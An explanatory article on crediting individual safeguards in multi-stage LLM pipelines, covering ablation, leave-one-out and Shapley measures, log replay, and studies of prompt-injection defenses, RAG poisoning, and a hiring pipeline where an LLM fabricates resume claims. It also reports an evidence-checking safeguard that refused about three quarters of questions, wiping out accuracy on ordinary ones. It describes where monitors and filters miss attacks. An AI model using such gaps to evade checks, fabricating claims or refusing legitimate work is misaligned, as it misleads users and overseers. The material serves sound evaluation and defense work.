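# Measuring what each safeguard adds in a multi-stage LLM system: retrospective ablation and cross-model review

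## What it means to credit one safeguard with an effect

In a multi-stage large language model (LLM) system, or pipeline, the output of one step, often a call to an LLM, becomes the input of the next. For example, a company might answer customer emails with a pipeline in which an LLM, the generator, drafts a reply. A filter made of text patterns and a small classifier stops drafts that contain another customer's data. A second LLM, the verifier, rejects claims that it cannot find in the company's own documents. At a final human checkpoint, an employee reads every reply that promises money. The filter, the verifier and the human checkpoint are safeguards, which are steps or rules meant to stop, correct or flag bad outputs.

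Crediting a safeguard with an effect means comparing what the pipeline lets through when the safeguard is in place with what it would let through without it. The first can be observed in ordinary use, but someone has to construct the second, usually by ablation, which means removing or disabling one part of a system to see what changes. The main difficulty is that other safeguards may catch the same bad outputs, so the measured effect depends on which of them are running.

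### Why builders and auditors want to know

Builders want to know what each safeguard adds because every safeguard uses resources. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) points out that each stage of a layered defense adds delay, memory use or another model call. The delay can be small. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports median delays of 20.5, 11.5 and 29.2 milliseconds for three layers around a chatbot, compared with 300 to 2,000 milliseconds for the chatbot's own answer. (Prompt injection is text that covertly gives instructions to a model. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the model answers from documents it has just looked up.) A safeguard that is itself an LLM costs more to run, and an employee costs more still.

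When a safeguard wrongly blocks work, the harm can go far beyond delay. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, added three safeguards to a system that answers questions about UK building rules. One of them checked each answer against its cited evidence and withheld what it could not confirm. Every configuration with this check lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary, unattacked questions.

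Auditors have a different reason to measure each safeguard's effect, because developers advertise layers. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), for example, describes three "independent" checks that a poisoned document must all get past. How much protection they provide together depends on whether they fail independently. If each check misses 20% of poisoned documents and the misses are unrelated, 0.8% get past all three. But if all three miss the same 20%, then 20% get through and the second and third checks add nothing.

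*Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards against severe harms such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable AI models. The report says that developers typically use several safeguards as "complementary layers of protection" and test them both singly and together. It says that testing one component at a time locates its weaknesses, finds problems earlier and shows what to improve. Testing the whole set gives a better picture of behavior in realistic use and can expose vulnerabilities that arise between components that each work correctly alone. The report adds that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model residual risk (the risk that remains with all safeguards on) against a baseline with none, and to use sensitivity analysis to see which factors matter most. This is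 the closest the report comes to dividing credit among safeguards, but it gives no rule for doing so.

### The basic measures

Suppose the email pipeline drafts 1,000 replies, of which 100 are bad. The filter stops 60 of the bad drafts and 30 good ones. Its recall, the share of bad drafts it stops, is 60%. Its precision, the share of stopped drafts that are bad, is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The 30 good drafts it stopped are false positives, and its false-positive rate is 30 out of the 900 good drafts, about 3.3%.

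A filter's precision depends on the share of drafts that are bad, even if the filter stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts had been bad, the filter, working at the same rates, would have caught 6 of them and stopped about 33 good ones, for a precision of roughly 15%. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a service where attacks are rare.

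Improving one measure can also worsen another. According to the Frontier Model Forum, detection systems with high recall often refuse harmless requests and add delay. This is why some developers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on its own guardrail software for AI agents, does this for a classifier named PromptGuard 2. On a private benchmark, the larger version of the classifier caught 97.5% of English-language jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) at a false-positive rate of 1%. Security papers often report the attack success rate instead of recall. This is the share of attacks that reach their goal, so a lower rate is better.

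### Three definitions of a contribution

Suppose a system has a set $N$ of $n$ safeguards, and $v(S)$ is the number of bad outputs that a subset $S$ of them catches. At least three quantities could count as the contribution of safeguard $i$.

Its effect alone is $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$: what it catches when it is the only safeguard. Its leave-one-out effect is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$: what the full system loses when $i$ goes and everything else stays. Its Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is its average added effect over all the orders in which someone could install the safeguards one by one. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard formula:

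$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to the safeguards already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible installation orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. These orders are hypothetical and don't depend on where each safeguard sits in the pipeline.

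Suppose two safeguards, A and B, check the same 100 bad outputs. A catches 60 and B catches 50, including 40 that A also catches. So A catches 20 that B misses, B catches 10 that A misses, and both miss 30. Together they catch 70.

Without A, B still catches its 50, so A's leave-one-out effect is 70 − 50 = 20. Without B, A still catches 60, so B's effect is 70 − 60 = 10. The Shapley value averages what each safeguard adds over the two possible orders. A adds 60 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 40. B adds 50 or 10, for an average of 30.

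| | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Safeguard B | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Sum | 110 | 30 | 70 |

Together the two safeguards catch 70 outputs, and only the last column adds up to that total. Adding up each safeguard's effect alone counts the 40 shared catches twice. The leave-one-out effects omit them, because when either safeguard is removed, the other still catches those outputs. The Shapley value credits 20 of them to each safeguard.

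The undercount is most severe when safeguards overlap completely. If a system runs the same filter twice, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although the two together may be stopping everything. Each zero correctly indicates that one copy can be removed if the other stays, but removing both would remove the protection. Jiang and colleagues describe leave-one-out scores as degenerating under redundancy.

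The three columns measure different things, so none of them is the single correct measure of a safeguard's contribution. A team that has no safeguards yet and can afford only one should compare each one's effect when used alone. A team that runs both and is considering dropping B to save money should look at B's leave-one-out effect, because without B, 10 more bad outputs per 100 will get through. The Shapley value suits a report that has to divide the total of 70 exactly between the two safeguards. It doesn't correspond to a decision a team would face, because it averages each safeguard's added effect over the possible installation orders.

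### Interaction, and what it does to published figures

Two safeguards interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is on. In the example, A adds 60 without B and 20 with it, so the interaction is 20 − 60 = −40, and the negative sign means that their effects overlap.

Interaction can also be positive. Suppose a filter only attaches warnings, and an employee reads only the drafts with warnings. Neither stops anything alone, but together they stop, say, 50 bad outputs. Each has an effect alone of 0 and a leave-one-out effect of 50, so the leave-one-out effects sum to 100, twice what the pair achieves. Summing leave-one-out effects therefore overstates the combined effect of safeguards that need each other, while understating it for safeguards that overlap. A real pipeline can easily contain both kinds.

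*LlamaFirewall* gives a real example with two safeguards. PromptGuard 2 scans incoming text for jailbreak phrasing. AlignmentCheck is an LLM that reads the agent's steps and flags departures from what the user asked for. Meta ran both over published records of ten models working through AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with planted hostile instructions. The attack success rate was 17.63% with neither safeguard, 7.53% with PromptGuard alone, 2.89% with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% with both.

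From these four numbers, PromptGuard's effect alone is 10.1 percentage points, its leave-one-out effect is 1.1 points and its Shapley value is 5.6. The paper reports the first of these, as a 57% drop in successful attacks. For a team that already runs AlignmentCheck, the relevant figure is 1.1 points. Adding PromptGuard also lowers task success by about 0.4 points (from 43.09% to 42.68%), which may well be a fair trade for a small, fast classifier. The overlap between the two safeguards might differ elsewhere, since the records contained one style of attack, and the paper says that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against a wider range.

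With three safeguards even the ranking can flip. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* tested all eight on/off combinations of an input screen, a rule that gives some text in the prompt more authority than the rest, and an output audit. The full set cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, or 60.1 points. The three contributions follow from its ablation table by arithmetic:

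| Reduction in attack success, in points | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screen | 27.2 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Authority rule | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Output audit | 32.8 | 20.2 | 25.5 |
| Sum | 79.6 | 46.7 | 60.1 |

The authority rule has the smallest effect when each layer is used alone, so a team short of money might drop it, but a team comparing leave-one-out effects would drop the input screen instead. The paper also concludes that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the layers' individual contributions. This is wrong for the single-layer reductions it reports, which sum to 79.6 points, while the full system achieves a reduction of 60.1. The claim holds only for the leave-one-out effects, and their sum falling short of the full reduction points to overlap between the layers rather than layers that strengthen one another.

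He also ran all eight combinations of three safeguards, and the interaction between them dominated the results. A filter that admits only documents from a registered list raised the share of correct answers to attacked questions by 43.5 percentage points when it was the only safeguard, but by 9.7 points when the other two were on. The gain shrank because the evidence check refused about three quarters of those questions anyway, so most of the answers that the filter had corrected never reached the user. He concludes that the safeguards' separate contributions cannot be isolated. That may be too strong, since a Shapley value can be computed for any complete set of combinations (here about 27 points for the document filter), but a builder can learn little about any one configuration from an average of effects that range from 10 to 44 points.

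### How far the Shapley value helps

The Shapley value is attractive because it follows from a few requirements that are hard to dispute. Jiang and colleagues list them: the shares add up to the whole, a component that adds nothing gets nothing, components that play the same role get the same share, and shares from separate totals can be summed. Some practical evidence also supports it. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranked the steps in an LLM agent's written instructions by Shapley value, by each step's effect on its own, by leave-one-out effect and at random, then deleted the top-ranked steps. Performance fell fastest with the Shapley ranking on all three tasks where the exact values were available. *ModelLens* (2026), studying a system that picks models for a task, found two inputs that each helped a lot in isolation but much less together. The Shapley scores captured this redundancy, which the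 leave-one-out scores obscured.

Testing each of $n$ safeguards alone, or removing each in turn, takes about $n+1$ configurations. Exact Shapley values require all $2^n$, which is eight for three safeguards and 1,024 for ten. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing each safeguard individually and then all of them together. With two safeguards, these tests and an undefended baseline cover all four configurations. With three or more, they don't, because neither kind of test runs the system with all but one safeguard.

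An average is also a poor fit when an auditor wants to know about a single incident. The best evidence comes from outside LLM systems. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, studied recommender systems in which nine overlapping search routes nominate items for a final list. They counted a component as responsible for an item's presence or absence if switching it off changed the outcome, either on its own or after other switches that had not changed the outcome. Switching off one component at a time recovered 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible cases. Shapley scores did better but weren't a substitute for this test. When some component was responsible for a missing item, the highest-scoring component was a responsible one in only 25% to 61% of incidents, depending on the dataset and the rule for merging routes.

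### The outcome and the noise

All of these quantities depend on which outcome is measured. In He's experiment, the evidence check alone cut attack success from 15.7% to 4.6%, but it also cut the share of attacked questions answered correctly from 42.1% to 4.6%, because it refused 72% of them. *RAGuard* (2026) has a milder case. One of its two layers brought measured attack success to zero by itself, so the other layer, a specially trained document retriever, has a leave-one-out effect of zero on that measure. The retriever did improve document ranking, raising the first of two quality scores from 0.259 to 0.314.

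Results also vary from run to run, because an LLM usually picks its words partly at random. The same input can produce a good answer in one run and a bad one in the next with no change to any safeguard. In He's three runs of the undefended system, the share of correct answers to attacked questions ranged from 38.9% to 47.2%. The document filter's effect of 43.5 points is far larger than that spread of about 8 points, so it is plainly real. The thesis's third safeguard, which checked a graph of extracted facts, had effects between −2.8 and +2.8 points, which He rightly treats as no measurable effect. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that randomness also affects the theory, since some of the properties that recommend the Shapley value can fail when each configuration draws fresh outputs.

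### Recorded runs and repeated runs

An investigator can estimate a safeguard's effect from the record of an earlier run, without generating new outputs. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses three detectors to find personal information in text and records which detector found which item. It works out what each of four detector combinations would have found by pooling their detectors' results from a single run. Nothing is rerun, so there is no run-to-run variation between the combinations. This method is sound as long as each detector would have found the same items without the others. Replaying a record becomes harder when a safeguard changes what later steps receive.

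Rerunning the pipeline lets the later steps respond to a change, but it also reintroduces random variation and adds the cost of extra model calls. Jiang and colleagues object that each change can rewrite the context for every later step, so the investigator ends up comparing two different conversations. The model may also have changed between runs. *Text2NGAC* (2026) studied a pipeline that extracts access rules from documents. It reports from its production record that the full system was 13.3 to 18.8 points more accurate than a single model at one stage, and it labels this a comparison of recorded stages, not an ablation with a part switched off. In tests that did switch parts off, their contributions depended on which dated version of the underlying model was used.

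Even "switching off" a safeguard can mean several things. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defenses against prompt injection and found that 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating components to measure their contributions. Only one evaluation fully described what happened to the inputs the missing component would have handled, and none kept a safeguard in place while replacing its verdicts with a fixed answer.

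### Reviewing as a safeguard and reviewing as a measurement

The 100 bad outputs in the worked example were bad by assumption. In a real study, a person or model called the adjudicator has to decide which outputs are bad. The verifier in the email pipeline is a safeguard being measured, and its verdict changes what the customer receives. The adjudicator works outside the pipeline and only affects the score. If one LLM does both jobs, the results can't show its blind spots, because it may well pass the same bad reply in both roles, and the study then records a success.

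*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* scores its output audit with much the same tests that the audit itself applies. The audit blocks any response whose similarity to the chatbot's confidential instructions reaches 0.85, and the scorer counts a leak at the same threshold, so a leak at 0.80 passes the audit and is not counted. For harmful content, both rely on the same classifier, Llama Guard 2. The scorers agreed closely with a human annotator on 100 samples (0.94 for leaks and 0.91 for harmful content, where 1 is perfect). That makes gross scoring errors unlikely, but 100 samples may contain few of the near misses that the audit lets through and the scorer would need to catch. The output audit has the largest contribution of the three layers by every definition, but some unknown part of that lead may come from the tests it shares with the scorer.

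## Comparing recorded outputs before and after a safeguard acts

The simplest retrospective ablation, meaning an ablation done on recorded runs, compares two versions of a single output. Suppose the employee at the end of the email pipeline can correct a draft before it goes out, and the company saves each draft before and after the employee's review. Without that review, the customer would have received the first version. An adjudicator scores both versions, and the difference in scores is the employee's effect on that email. Both versions come from the same run, so run-to-run variation can't explain the difference.

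### When the earlier copy is a fair stand-in

The comparison depends on two conditions. The first is that the model would have written the same draft without the safeguard. A model may write differently if it reads in its prompt that someone will check its work. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports tests of three models whose prompts named simulated auditors. With two auditors named, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 1.00 to 0.43, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect. This is only weak evidence, because the auditors also endorsed a wrong answer, and the models that failed may simply have deferred to it.

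Retries also violate the first condition. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) describes a resume-rewriting system in which a failed check adds a warning to the next prompt and the model tries again, so only the first draft is unaffected by the check. A rule in the prompt acts while the model is writing, which leaves no earlier version to compare. Measuring its effect requires separate runs with and without the rule.

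The second condition is that nothing downstream would have caught the same error. It fails in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), whose benchmark has 65 defects planted in the pipeline's software tools. An automatic gate checks each tool first, and an LLM reviewer reads whatever the gate lets through. The gate stopped 18 defects and the reviewer 46, so a before-and-after count would credit the gate with 18. But with one gate check disabled at a time, the reviewer caught every defect that the missing check had stopped, so each check's leave-one-out effect on this benchmark was zero. The before-and-after count measures what the gate removes at its own position, but it overstates what the pipeline would lose without any one check.

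Earlier safeguards also affect this comparison, because they determine which errors are left to catch. The method is older than LLMs. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) scored 217 dictated notes at each stage of processing. The speech-recognition text had 7.4 errors per 100 words, which fell to 0.4 after a transcriptionist's edit and 0.3 after a physician's review and signature. The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors, and the physicians' review reduced the remaining 461 by 29%. The physicians saw only the errors the transcriptionists had missed, so we can't tell from these figures how many they would have found in the raw text.

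The result also depends on whether one counts errors or the notes that contain them. After the transcriptionists' edit, 94% of the errors were gone, but 58.1% of the notes still contained at least one.

### The hiring-pipeline study

The single-author preprint *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, July 2026) compares outputs before and after a human checkpoint in an LLM pipeline and also tests a prompt rule. In the pipeline, an LLM rewrites a candidate's resume to suit a job description, writes interview questions based on the new resume, and later gives feedback on the candidate's answers. If the LLM invents a certificate in the first step, it may write a question about that certificate in the second.

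The benchmark has 10 synthetic resumes and 20 job descriptions, two for each resume. One of the two matches about 75% of its requirements to the resume and the other about 45%. Each resume comes with a claim sheet, which lists everything the candidate can truthfully claim, and an absence list of plausible things the candidate lacks. Nearly every job description asks for one item on the absence list as bait. Takano ran each of the 20 pairs three times under each of three conditions, for 180 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

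- In the automated baseline, the steps ran with an ordinary prompt and no safeguard.
- In the prompt-rule condition, the first prompt also forbade unsupported additions, upgraded qualifiers and similar distortions.
- In the checkpoint condition, the prompts were those of the baseline, but a human reviewer corrected the resume against its claim sheet before the next step, and later the interview questions.

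A model from another vendor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared each rewritten resume with the original and its two lists. Each unsupported or distorted claim it flagged counts as one finding. For the checkpoint condition, it scored the resumes before and after human review. Comparing these scores is better than counting the reviewer's edits, because an edit may not be a correction. For example, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians who often reorganized or condensed AI drafts. Attempts to fix errors can also fail. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that revise earlier answers to math and science questions. In their 14 test groups, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

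The baseline averaged 6.80 findings per resume, and 58 of its 60 resumes had at least one. With the prompt rule, the average fell to 0.92, an 86% reduction, but half the resumes still had at least one. At the checkpoint, the average fell from 6.88 before review to 2.82 after it, a 59% reduction.

The two conditions for a before-and-after comparison hold reasonably well here. The model received the same prompts with and without the reviewer, so it had no sign that anyone would check its work. The drafts awaiting review closely resembled the baseline's (6.88 findings against 6.80, and again 58 of 60 with at least one), which suggests that chance differences between sets of runs were small. No later step changes the resume. If the outcome were a false premise in an interview question, the second checkpoint might catch some of the same errors, and the comparison would then overstate what the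 first one adds. Takano reports results only for the resumes.

### What happened in the 60 reviewed runs

Of the 60 resumes sent to the reviewer, 58 (96.7%) had at least one finding before review and 45 (75.0%) had at least one afterwards. The reviewer removed every finding from 14 resumes, while one that had been clean had a finding after review. Another 44 had findings both before and after, and one was clean both times. The number of findings fell by 59% while the share of flawed resumes fell by only 22 percentage points, presumably because many of the 44 improved without becoming clean.

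Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general accounting for such a table. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are good beforehand, $r$ the recovery rate (the share of bad outputs that become good) and $h$ the harm rate (the share of good outputs that become bad). The change in the share of good outputs is then

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,h$$

Here $p$ is 2/60, $r$ is 14/58 and $h$ is 1/2, so $\Delta$ is 13/60, or 21.7 points. The same reviewer could do more harm than good on better drafts, because fewer would need repair and more could be harmed. In one of Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-70B reconsidered its own answers to yes-or-no questions. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and overturned only 5.4% of its right ones, but that meant 122 corrections and 159 new errors.

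Takano's harm rate is almost useless as an estimate because it is based on two resumes. Takano attributes the one new finding to the review, but the model judge might equally have missed a flaw in the first copy and flagged the same flaw in the second.

### Why the test counts pairs

The 60 runs are not independent. Three runs of one resume against one job description share the same true claims and the same bait, so they tend to go wrong in similar ways. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analyzing such responses as if each came from an independent participant. On the code benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), pooling repeated runs overstated or understated the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

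Takano therefore averages the three runs of each pair and applies a sign test to the 20 averages, counting only whether each pair got better or worse. The share of resumes with any finding fell in nine pairs, rose in one and stayed the same in ten. If review made no difference, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would have probability 22/1,024, or about .02. The same test on individual runs, with 14 improved and one worse, would give about .001 and make the evidence look about twenty times stronger.

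The abstract reports this p-value for the fall in findings per resume, but the 9-to-1 split is for the share of resumes with any finding. The effective sample may also be smaller than 20 pairs, since each resume appears in two of them.

### The ranking depends on the measure

The reviewer removed some kinds of error far more reliably than others:

| Type of finding | Before review | After review | Removed |
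|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Items from the absence list | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered claims, such as an inflated role | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new unsupported claims | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

The order is plausible, since an invented name is easier to spot than a missing "basic". But the 100% is based on only six cases, and a reviewer who misses a quarter of invented identities would still catch all six about 18% of the time.

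Which safeguard looks better depends on what the investigator counts:

| Measure, after the safeguard | Prompt rule | Human checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per resume | 0.92 | 2.82 |
| Resumes with at least one finding | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Invented identity details | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped qualifiers | 0 | 10 |
| Absence-list items the job had not asked for, per resume | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Resumes that claimed the baited requirement | 5.3% | 1.8% |
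| Fit with the job description, out of 5 | 4.55 | 4.75 |

The prompt rule did better on most measures of fabrication, although the difference in the share of flawed resumes could be chance (p = .21). The checkpoint did better against bait, but only by two resumes. Its reviewer followed a written procedure that ended with a check of the job's requirements. Before review, 47.4% of resumes claimed the baited requirement. After review, one of 57 did, compared with three of 57 under the prompt rule.

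Takano argues for the checkpoint partly by claiming that it guaranteed against invented identities and that no prompt did. The study's own counts contradict this, because the prompt rule also left no invented identities. The claim that the two safeguards complement each other is better supported, because the rule eliminated dropped qualifiers, which the reviewer often missed.

### The combination that the study did not run

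Takano recommends using both safeguards but did not test them together. Takano reports deferring the combined condition to keep each safeguard's effect separable. But adding it as a fourth condition wouldn't have affected the other three, and would have let Takano measure how the safeguards interact.

The prompt rule left about 55 findings in 60 resumes, of which 40 were new unsupported claims. If the reviewer removed each type at the rate in the table, about 0.4 findings per resume would remain. This rough forecast assumes that the reviewer works just as carefully on cleaner drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common. Almost all its reviews used either none or all nine of the available lookups, and it switched from none to all nine at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%. Half of Takano's resumes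 still had a finding under the prompt rule, so a reviewer that responded the same way would probably keep checking. The harm rate is less certain, because half the drafts would now have no findings when they reached the reviewer.

The closest tested combination comes from Indukuri and Agrawal, whose later checks were automatic. On 25 synthetic resumes, their undefended system averaged 2.48 detected errors. A prompt rule alone reduced the average to zero, while the full set of five safeguards averaged 0.12, a difference they attribute mostly to false alarms in one detector. Because the prompt rule left no detected errors, the later checks could not show a further reduction. The detectors covered only a few patterns, such as technologies newer than the job and changed company names, so the resumes could still have contained other errors. Indukuri and Agrawal say that the result for the prompt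 rule does not carry over to other models or higher randomness settings, but in those tests they compared only the undefended system with the full set.

### How far to trust the hiring figures

In Takano's study, the author was also the reviewer at the checkpoint and the human who validated the model judge. Takano blindly scored 20 resumes from all conditions and agreed with the judge on 17 about whether any fabrication was present. A second look at the three disagreements found one human miss, one miss by the judge and one false alarm by the judge, so the judge was correct on 18 of 20. With only 20 resumes, the initial agreement of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. The check also covered only whether a resume had any finding, and nobody validated the judge's counts of findings, which are the main measure.

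Using a judge from another vendor guards against a model favoring its own output, but the judge and the reviewer worked from the same claim sheets. If a sheet wrongly omitted a true claim, the reviewer might delete that claim from the output, and the judge would count the deletion as a success. Indukuri and Agrawal report a more extreme case in their study, where one safeguard and the detector that scored it ran the same code. The detector could never find an error the safeguard had missed, so they warn readers not to treat its zeros as measurements.

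The logged departures from the review procedure matter less. The reviewer approved one resume without editing it, and Takano kept that run in the results, so they slightly understate the checkpoint's effect. Two other lapses concerned interview questions. In a supplementary test with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, 18 of 20 baseline resumes contained fabrication. The test included neither safeguard, so it doesn't show how they would affect that model.

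Takano suggests the checkpoint's measured effect is plausibly a lower bound because the reviewer had no software to match sentences to source claims. But the reviewer had a complete list of the true claims, which a recruiter would rarely have (a candidate checking their own resume would come closer). Reviewers in other studies caught less than Takano's 59%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an employer whose recruiters run a similar checkpoint without a list of true claims has little reason to expect them to catch at least 59%.

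## Replaying recorded runs without one safeguard

A before-and-after comparison isn't enough when an output that gets past one safeguard goes on to another, because the investigator also has to work out what the later steps would have done with it. Replay means recomputing a recorded run under a changed rule. It takes five steps:

1. Fix the log. The investigator decides which runs count, stops adding to the record, and can register the planned analysis before looking at any results.
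2. Reproduce the recorded outcome. With every rule left as it was, the recomputation should give the result in the log. If the log shows 20 bad emails sent and the recomputation gives 23, the log is incomplete, the code is wrong or some step is random.
3. Change one rule. For example, the filter now passes every draft.
4. Recompute whatever depends on that rule.
5. Compare the new outcome with the reproduced one.

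There are two ways to do the fourth step. An investigator can use only the verdicts already in the log, as in the *SurrogateShield* comparison of detector combinations, but the log has no verdict on an input that a safeguard never received. The investigator can instead run the later steps again on their new inputs. This supplies the missing verdicts but adds the cost and randomness of any rerun.

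### A filter followed by a verifier

Of the email pipeline's 1,000 drafts, 100 are bad. The filter blocks 60 of these, and the verifier catches 20 of the remaining 40. Without the employee at the end, customers would receive the other 20.

Without the verifier, customers would have received all 40 bad drafts that passed the filter. The log contains everything needed for this calculation. The verifier's leave-one-out effect is 20.

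Without the filter, another 60 bad drafts would have reached the verifier. It never saw them, so the log doesn't show how many it would have caught. If it caught a share $q$ of them, and still caught the same 20 of the other 40, customers would have received $20 + 60(1-q)$ bad replies:

| Share of the 60 that the verifier would catch | Bad replies sent without the filter | Filter's leave-one-out effect |
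|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 26 | 6 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

The verifier caught half of the 40 bad drafts that the filter passed, but the 50% row may not apply to the 60 that the filter blocked, because those drafts may be different. If they were the blatant cases, the verifier might catch nearly all of them. If they contained another customer's data, it might catch almost none, since it only checks for claims that the company's documents don't support, and the leaked data may be accurate.

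An investigator using just the stored results can calculate the effect of the last safeguard, but can only set upper and lower limits on the effect of an earlier one. The limits differ by the number of bad items the earlier safeguard blocked, so the uncertainty is greatest for early safeguards that block the most. The same uncertainty applies to false positives, because the filter also stopped 30 good drafts and the log doesn't show how many of those the verifier would have stopped too.

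If the company kept the blocked drafts, the investigator can run the verifier on all of them now, or on a random sample. If the verifier caught 15 of 20 sampled drafts, the best estimate would be 35 bad replies without the filter, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 50.

The calculation can be wrong even for the last safeguard if the generator receives feedback from it. For example, the verifier's objections might stay in the generator's context while it writes later emails. Without the verifier, the generator would have written different drafts from the first objection onwards, and the log doesn't contain those drafts.

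### Replacing the missing steps with a formula

Some investigators assume a formula for what the change would do to the final score, rather than setting limits or executing the later steps. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) did this in *State-Centric Decision Process* for an agent they designed. Before each action, the agent writes down a condition the action should bring about, such as having a metal pot in its inventory. A validator, which relies on an LLM in four of their five benchmarks, checks the result against that condition. If the check fails, the agent tries again, and after a set number of failures it makes a new plan.

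To estimate what the validator adds, Jeong and colleagues counted how often the first attempt at a step had passed the check. For a run with score $S$ and $m$ completed steps, of which $m_1$ passed at the first attempt, their estimate of the score without the validator is

$$S_{\text{without}} = S \times \frac{m_1}{m}$$

A run that scored 80 and passed three of its four steps on the first attempt would drop to 60. On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, about 40% of the completed steps had needed a retry. This is consistent with the fall in score from 31.8 to 19.0 shown below.

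| Benchmark | Full system | Estimate without the validator | Competing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 59.2 | 15.7 | 30.4 to 47.9 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 31.8 | 19.0 | 14.5 to 28.3 |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 67.2 | 16.2 | 34.4 to 67.0 |
| MuSiQue (two- to four-step questions) | 51.9 | 10.1 | 12.8 to 43.8 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 96.7 | 75.0 | no figure on this scale |

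(The ablation table in the paper labels the AssistantBench figures as exact match, but 31.8 is the system's accuracy in the main results, where its exact-match score is 14.9. The competing systems' range is therefore for accuracy.)

The formula assumes that removing the validator wouldn't change what the agent did next, which Jeong and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They call their estimates "an optimistic bound" because unchecked errors would probably lead to further errors and lower the score more. If they are right, the validator's true effect is at least as large as the estimate in the table.

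That argument covers only one source of error, and others work in the opposite direction. The formula assumes the validator's verdicts are correct, so a correct first attempt that the validator wrongly rejected counts as an error it caught. If that happened in the run that scored 80, the estimated loss would be 20 points and the true loss zero. Jeong and colleagues name inaccurate validation as the main cause of failure on ScienceWorld. On AssistantBench, the system accepts any finding with substantive content after two rejections in a row, so some of the rejections behind the 40% may not have blocked anything. Because $m_1/m$ can't exceed 1, the formula also can't show that the agent would do better without its validator.

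Scores from competing systems also cast doubt on the claim that these estimates are optimistic. The estimates without the validator are below the scores of all six competitors on ScienceWorld, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and below six of seven on AssistantBench. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning and action without this kind of check, scored 36.4 on ScienceWorld with the same underlying model. If the new agent's estimate of 15.7 is optimistic, then without its validator it would score less than half as much as ReAct. The comparison can't settle the matter, because the systems differ and most of the competitors' figures come from their own papers.

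The agent's score without the validator also depends on what "without the validator" means. Jeong and colleagues define it as a validator that passes everything. Their agent's plan for boiling water has 7 conditions, while the reference solution takes 36 actions. An agent that ticked off one condition per action would reach the end of its plan after about seven actions and could well score below 15.7. An agent that kept working without any checks might do about as well as ReAct. The recorded runs can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Finding out would require running the agent without its validator.

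### Executing the later stages again

Li and colleagues' audit of a recommender system showed how little one-at-a-time ablation can recover. In what they call stage-faithful replay, they switch a component off and recompute every stage from the first affected one onwards, using the same trained models and rules.

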